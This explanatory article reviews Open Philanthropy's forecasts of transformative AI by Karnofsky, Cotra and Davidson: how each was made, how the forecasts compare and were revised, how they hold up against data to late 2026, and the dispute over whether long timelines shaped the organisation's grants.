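Karnofsky combined these forecasts in his 2021 blog series "The Most Important Century", which argues that AI could make this century the most important in human history. In *AI Timelines*, he put the probability of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. He listed three sources with numbers for the same period:

| Source | By 2036 | By mid-century | By 2100 |
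|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of AI researchers | about 20% | about 50% (2060) | about 70% |
| Biological anchors | more than 10% | about 50% (2055) | about 80% |
| Semi-informative priors | 8% | 13% (2060) | 20% |
| Karnofsky's own estimate | more than 10% | about 50% (2060) | about two-thirds |

The survey, published in 2017, asked about human-level machine intelligence. Karnofsky noted that a minority of participants were asked a slightly different question and gave much later dates. He also saw signs that the researchers had not thought very hard about the matter. *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI Timelines* puts the survey's probability for 2036 at 25%.

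Karnofsky found Cotra's model the most informative of the three, and his own best guesses were similar to its results. He suspected its dates were too late, but he preferred to be cautious about such a large claim.

In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky used Davidson's 8% for a different purpose, to answer the objection that such an extreme event needs extraordinary evidence. He had discussed this objection before, but now took it to mean that the event seems very unlikely from some simple starting point. Davidson's report supplied a simple starting point, and its probability was not very low. Karnofsky concluded that specific evidence about AI did not have to overcome an enormous burden of proof.

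This means that his estimate was not an average of the three rows. If the starting point is 8%, evidence about AI has to multiply the odds by only about 1.3 to reach 10% by 2036. Getting from 13% to 50% by 2060 requires multiplying them by almost seven. The 2036 claim therefore depends much less on Cotra's model than the 2060 claim does. Karnofsky did not explain how he had weighted his sources. The red-teaming critique found his estimates consistent with those sources but recommended that he explain the weighting.

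### Are these forecasts of the same thing?

The four Open Philanthropy figures for 2036 look close together, but they cover different events and periods:

| Forecast | Event | Main evidence | Years covered | Probability | Average yearly chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky, 2016 | Transformative AI | Advisors' judgment of AI research | 20 | at least 10% | at least 0.5% |
| Cotra, 2020 | Transformative AI | Compute needed and affordable | 16 | about 15% | 1.0% |
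| Davidson, 2021 | AGI | Research inputs and the lack of AGI so far | 16 | 8% | 0.5% |
| Karnofsky, 2021 | Transformative AI, especially PASTA | All of these approaches, plus surveys | 15 | more than 10% | more than 0.7% |

The last column assumes the same chance every year, which none of the forecasters believed, but it makes forecasts over different periods comparable. At Davidson's yearly rate, the chance over 20 years would be almost exactly 10%. So his result is lower than Karnofsky's 2016 figure mainly because it covers less time.

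Karnofsky kept his figure at "at least 10%" while the time remaining shrank from 20 years to 15. If he had started with exactly 10%, with an equal chance each year, five years without transformative AI would have reduced the chance for the remaining 15 to 7.6%. Restating the same minimum raises the minimum yearly chance by about a third. It does not show that he had become more confident, since a person who privately believed 20% on both occasions could have made both statements.

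Open Philanthropy needed only a minimum estimate to decide which projects to prioritise. Cotra told Filan that it mainly wanted to know whether there was a convincing case that transformative AI could plausibly arrive within 10 to 20 years. If the earliest plausible date had been more than 30 years away, it would have shifted its focus from current machine learning researchers towards slower projects, such as work with high school students.

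The predicted events are harder to reconcile than the dates. Karnofsky acknowledged in a footnote to *AI Timelines* that listing the probabilities together was a simplification. All of them concern something at least as capable as PASTA, so they should, if anything, underestimate the chance of PASTA itself. He didn't consider this a major issue. The red-teaming critique argued that this view needed justification, because the underestimate could be large if PASTA is much easier to build than human-level AI.

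Agreement between the forecasts is also weaker evidence than it would be if separate groups had produced them. Six of the nine works in Karnofsky's summary came from Open Philanthropy, and his 2021 estimate rests partly on Cotra's and Davidson's, so it can't independently confirm either. Cotra's and Davidson's estimates also overlap, because Davidson's compute-based estimates include Cotra's unadjusted figures for a human lifetime and for evolution, and assume a similar fall in the price of compute. An error in these shared inputs would affect both results, although Davidson's calendar-year and researcher-year estimates don't use compute.

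One early reader of Cotra's draft argued against averaging her forecast with others, because averaging the final dates treats her framework as just one more opinion. The reader thought everyone should start from her framework and adjust its inputs. For example, someone who thinks data is the real bottleneck can enter a higher requirement and a slower rate of improvement.

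## How were the estimates revised, and how do they look in late 2026?

In August 2022, Cotra raised her probability of transformative AI by 2036 from about 15% to about 35% and moved her median from about 2050 to about 2040. She also put the probability at 15% by 2030 and 60% by 2050, and said she expected all these numbers to be volatile.

She measured the change for 2036 as a ratio of odds. A probability of 15% means odds of about 0.18 (0.15/0.85), and 35% means odds of about 0.54 (0.35/0.65), which is about three times as high. So in her judgment, what she had seen and worked out since 2020 was about three times as likely if transformative AI arrives by 2036 as if it doesn't. The same factor would raise a probability of 50% to 75%.

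Readers found it odd that the new numbers imply a sharp drop in the yearly chance of transformative AI after 2040. If it hasn't arrived by 2036, they give it a 23% chance of arriving in the next four years, but only a 20% chance over the whole following decade if it hasn't arrived by 2040. Cotra replied that spending on training was rising fast from a low base and couldn't keep doing so for long, so the yearly chance should fall once that growth slowed. One reader accepted this but doubted that anyone could date the slowdown so precisely to 2040.

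### Was it still the same target?

In 2020 Cotra pictured a system that could do almost everything a remote worker does, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought a system that could automate most of machine learning research and engineering would be enough. For example, if human researchers would need ten more years to work out how to train an AI scientist, first getting AI developers that sped up the field tenfold would cut that to one year.

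The lower bar affected Cotra's other inputs. Automating one field should take a smaller model than automating all of them. She had expected training to need long horizons mainly because a transformative system would have to learn unfamiliar skills quickly, but she now thought the first such systems could do without that ability. She gave more weight to short horizons and added an anchor for a language model scaled up to roughly the size of a brain.

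Some of her reasons were unrelated to the target. She had underestimated how much compute a dollar bought in 2020 nearly tenfold. At the growth rates in her original model, that correction alone makes a given training run affordable about two and a half years sooner. Deep learning had also kept improving with scale, and progress on some benchmarks had been faster than forecasters expected. Other reasons favored a later date. Companies had made less commercial use of language models than she expected, and new research suggested that a model of a given size needs more training data than she had assumed.

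Cotra didn't divide the change among these causes, but she listed them in rough order of importance, with the lower bar first, and the next two partly depend on it. Whether the target really changed depends on how quickly automated AI research would lead to automated science. If it takes a year or so, the old and new figures refer to nearly the same date. One reader doubted that it would be so quick, because frontier research needs compute as well as people. The benchmark results that had surprised forecasters came largely from simple methods and huge amounts of compute, which extra researchers, human or artificial, would not have supplied. If that objection is right, part of the 35% comes from the easier target, and the factor of three overstates how much the evidence had changed.

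### Davidson's second model and the 2043 contest

In 2023 Open Philanthropy published another report by Davidson, which added this kind of feedback to Cotra's framework. Davidson mainly estimated how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, measured by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. He guessed that this would require about 10,000 times as much effective compute, meaning physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. In his best-guess scenario, human investment alone would produce that increase in about 12 years. With AI doing a growing share of the research, it would take about five years, and the median across simulations with varied inputs is about three.

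The model's median year for AGI is 2043, ten years earlier than the 2053 Davidson gives for Cotra's original model. Both models use the same distribution for the compute needed to train AGI. The difference comes from a higher limit on spending, the speed-up from automation, and the possibility of reaching full automation sooner by using enormous amounts of compute to run the systems. Davidson's 2021 prior reached 50% only after 2100, but this doesn't contradict the 2023 result, because Davidson deliberately set aside how AI works when constructing the prior. The 2023 model assumes that enough compute would have produced AGI even with 2020 methods. It also leaves out possible data bottlenecks and delays in deployment.

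The year 2043 appeared independently in an essay contest. In *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, Schukraft and Favaloro (2023) asked for essays that would influence the organisation's views on either the probability of AGI by 1 January 2043 or the risk of catastrophe if AGI arrived by 2070. They defined AGI as AI that people could quickly and affordably train to do nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks, at human cost or less. The contest succeeded one by the Future Fund, a grantmaker that had collapsed with the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. In 2023, 2043 was about 20 years away, as 2036 had been in 2016.

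According to Open Philanthropy, the judges' own probabilities of AGI by 2043 ranged from about 10% to about 45%. Even the highest was below the 50% in Davidson's model. Cotra's 2022 numbers imply more than 50% by 2043, but they are for transformative AI. The judges came from both the global health and the longtermist sides of the organisation.

Most of the six winning essays concerned the danger from AI rather than its arrival date. The exception was *AGI and the EMH* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023), one of the two first-prize entries. It argued that if investors expected transformative AI soon, long-term real interest rates would be high, because people have less reason to save if they expect to become much richer or to die. Yet real rates at 30- to 50-year horizons were low. The essay concludes that either such AI is unlikely within that period or markets are badly underestimating it,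 and low rates alone are consistent with both. A commenter in the 2025 dispute over Open Philanthropy's beliefs pointed out that some of its advisors had earned outsized returns by betting on faster AI progress than markets expected, which is some evidence that markets are underestimating it.

In *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, Schukraft (2023) announced a separate $75,000 prize to the Forecasting Research Institute for a 2022 tournament on existential risk, calling its results the best recent challenge to Open Philanthropy's worldview. Replying to a reader on the forum copy of the announcement, the organiser said the winning essays had not changed the judges' views much. The judges had wanted the best challenges to their own position, so it was unsurprising that the winners were more sceptical of AI risk than the judges were.

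### Where the old inputs went wrong

By 2026, Cotra's inputs could be checked against five years of data. Scott Alexander did this in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, drawing on a 2025 report card in which John Crox had checked Davidson's second model against measurements by Epoch AI. Cotra had been fairly close on how fast spending would grow and how fast compute would get cheaper, but she had badly underestimated algorithmic progress. She assumed algorithms would improve by about 30% a year, and the measured rate was about 200%. Effective compute therefore grew 10.7-fold a year, compared with the 3.6-fold she had projected.

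Effective compute grows about 600-fold in five years at the forecast rate of 3.6-fold a year, and about 140,000-fold at the measured rate of 10.7-fold a year. Starting from GPT-3, which took roughly 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train in 2020, it would reach Cotra's central medium-horizon estimate around 2040 at the forecast rate, or around 2031 if the measured rate lasts. Crox put Epoch's numbers into Davidson's second model and got a forecast of AGI in 2030. Alexander remarked that this matches current expectations, which is a weaker test than matching events.

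Cotra based her rate of algorithmic progress mainly on the same OpenAI study of image recognition that Davidson used in 2021, which implies an improvement of about 68% a year. She chose a slower rate because she reasoned that researchers could optimise directly for a simple benchmark but not for a transformative task nobody had yet achieved. Later research found that measured progress can differ by a factor of ten between tasks and is faster on hard ones, where there is more room for improvement. Cotra had acknowledged that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other main input. But the model used a single value for the rate rather than a range, so its final probabilities did not fully reflect her doubts. It gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's typical median forecast.

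Yudkowsky had expected a new approach to AI to make such calculations useless. Alexander thinks none has appeared, and that progress has been about as smooth and measurable as Cotra assumed. He still thinks Yudkowsky reached the right conclusion about dates. Yudkowsky had argued that if existing methods wouldn't work until the 2050s, researchers would probably find better ones first. Existing methods then worked sooner than Cotra had forecast.

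Davidson's 2021 prior also included a spending forecast, in which the largest training run reached $1 billion by 2036. Cotra had expected that level in 2025. If her spending path was about right, as Alexander judges, Davidson's was roughly a decade too slow. Correcting it would change his result little, because even a $100 billion run raises his basic compute-based estimate only to 13%. The tournament forecasters were further off. A participant in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* recalled that in 2022 the forecasters had predicted that the largest training run would cost $35 million in 2024 and only $300 million in 2050.

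### Current forecasts

Karnofsky's estimate has changed the most. In a December 2025 reply to Yudkowsky, he put the probability at more than 50% by 2036, "indeed by 2031 or so". That is outside the range he considered reasonable in 2021. He accepted that his earlier timelines might count as bad, depending on how foreseeable the change was, but said he knew of very few people whose comparably specific forecasts looked more correct.

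Cotra told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast, that by the early 2030s AI would probably surpass the best human experts at every task they can do remotely. She thought such systems might control enough machinery within another year or two to run the factories that make their chips. Her 2020 model had given only about an 11% chance that anyone could afford to train transformative AI by 2032.

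| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky, December 2025 | Transformative AI | more than 50% by about 2031 |
| Cotra, interview recorded in 2025 | Better than top human experts at all remote work | probably early 2030s |
| Davidson's second model with Epoch's data, 2025 | AI that can do practically all cognitive tasks | 2030 |
| Commenter on Yudkowsky's post, December 2025 | AI able to kill everyone and run the economy alone | about 55% by 2037 |
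| Matthew Barnett, December 2025 | Tenfold faster economic growth | median around 2045 |

In the Effective Altruism Forum copy of *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Barnett argued that Cotra's original median of about 2050 was still reasonable for the event she had defined. Alexander, writing about AGI, considered a date in the 2050s no longer plausible. The two were judging different milestones, and both could be right if AI matches human workers well before it transforms economic growth.

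The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts a narrower event: the arrival of an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the group reported that it had moved its dates slightly earlier and was somewhat more confident in them.

In December 2024, Cotra made predictions about AI in 2025. She later wrote in Planned Obsolescence that she had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmark scores and much too pessimistic about AI companies' revenue. Slow commercial use had been one of her reasons for caution in 2022.

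### Did long timelines steer the money?

Yudkowsky criticised how Open Philanthropy used its forecasts. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* he recalled staff telling him in person that Cotra's report represented the kind of view that would determine his institute's chances of funding. He asked for evidence that people who expected AI sooner had real power over substantial grants before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, rather than evidence that the organisation tolerated internal dissent.

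A commenter whom another participant identifies as Buck replied that, as far as he could tell, most of Open Philanthropy's AI safety money had gone to work aimed at shorter timelines and higher risk than Yudkowsky described. Many staff thought those scenarios were easier to influence, so they had reason to focus on them even if they considered them unlikely. A former researcher at CHAI, an AI safety centre that Open Philanthropy funded, agreed that long timelines had made little difference to technical grants. The researcher had once asked a staff member for an opinion, but the staff member didn't give one because they didn't want grantees to tailor their work to it.

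Others disputed this account of what people had believed. The philosopher William MacAskill had the impression that people around Open Philanthropy generally expected AI sooner than Cotra's report estimated. Toby Ord described a 2017 exercise in which eight people, many of them well-known staff of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, each drew a probability curve for AGI. Their medians ran from 2024 to 2079, and the middle value was 2034. Ord's figures are good evidence against the part of the charge aimed at Oxford, but his colleagues did not control Open Philanthropy's budget.

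Karnofsky judged forecasts separately from the decisions based on them. Many people with the shortest timelines had wanted more money for alignment research and less effort on policy, and he thought following that advice would often have led to worse results.

Yudkowsky was not persuaded. He argued that a funder who says AI is probably far off and probably won't kill everyone will attract researchers who write papers to suit that view, and he thought such papers do more harm than good. He saw the 2023 contest as another example, because its prizes had gone to arguments for later dates and lower risk. But an engineer who had worked on Davidson's second model said that its basic argument existed in a spreadsheet by December 2021, almost a year before ChatGPT. So the organisation was paying for work on earlier dates at the time, although this doesn't show which forecasts guided its grants.

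In her 2022 revision, Cotra wrote that her shorter timelines should in theory move money towards AI risk from areas such as biological risk. In practice they didn't, because the organisation already wanted to spend more on AI and didn't have enough capacity to find and assess grants. This makes it less likely that a different median would have changed total AI spending. It might still have changed who received the money, but both sides relied on memory for that, without a breakdown of the grants.

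### December 2026 against the original definitions

People now use "AGI" for much weaker systems than the ones these forecasts describe. Cotra told 80,000 Hours about a 2024 panel where about seven of ten speakers expected that by 2030 AI would be able to do everything humans can. Eight of the ten then said that AI would create more jobs than it destroyed over the next decade. When she asked about the tension between these two answers, some said that we more or less have AGI already.

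The Remote Labor Index tests part of Davidson's definition of AGI by giving AI agents real freelance projects and counting how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the test in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent scored 2.5%. Thirteen months later, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). That is a large rise, but the best agent still fails more than half of the projects, so AI has not reached Davidson's AGI. It also falls short of Karnofsky's 2016 condition that AI be able to do most of the world's paid work.

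At least in mathematics, AI has come closer to PASTA, Karnofsky's term for systems that automate essentially all the human work behind scientific progress. An AI-assisted proof settled the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. On 4 December, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major problem in topology, as GeekRadar (December 2026) reported in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere*. Leading mathematicians had failed to reach either result. However, PASTA would also have to cover sciences that need laboratories or clinical trials, which mathematics does not.

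The growth test is the furthest from being met. In her interview with Filan, *Forecasting transformative AI*, Cotra described a world economy that doubles every two and a half years instead of every 25. The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026 (Axios, November 2026, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*), which would double it in about 16 years. Some of that growth came from building AI infrastructure rather than from using AI. Output per hour rose by only 2.1% over the year (US Bureau of Labor Statistics, November 2026, *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*), which is near the bottom of its recent range.

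Those figures alone don't rule out that transformative AI already exists, because companies may take years to adopt software that meets Cotra's definition. But today's agents would meet it only if fully adopting them raised growth to at least 20% a year, and they still fail most freelance projects.
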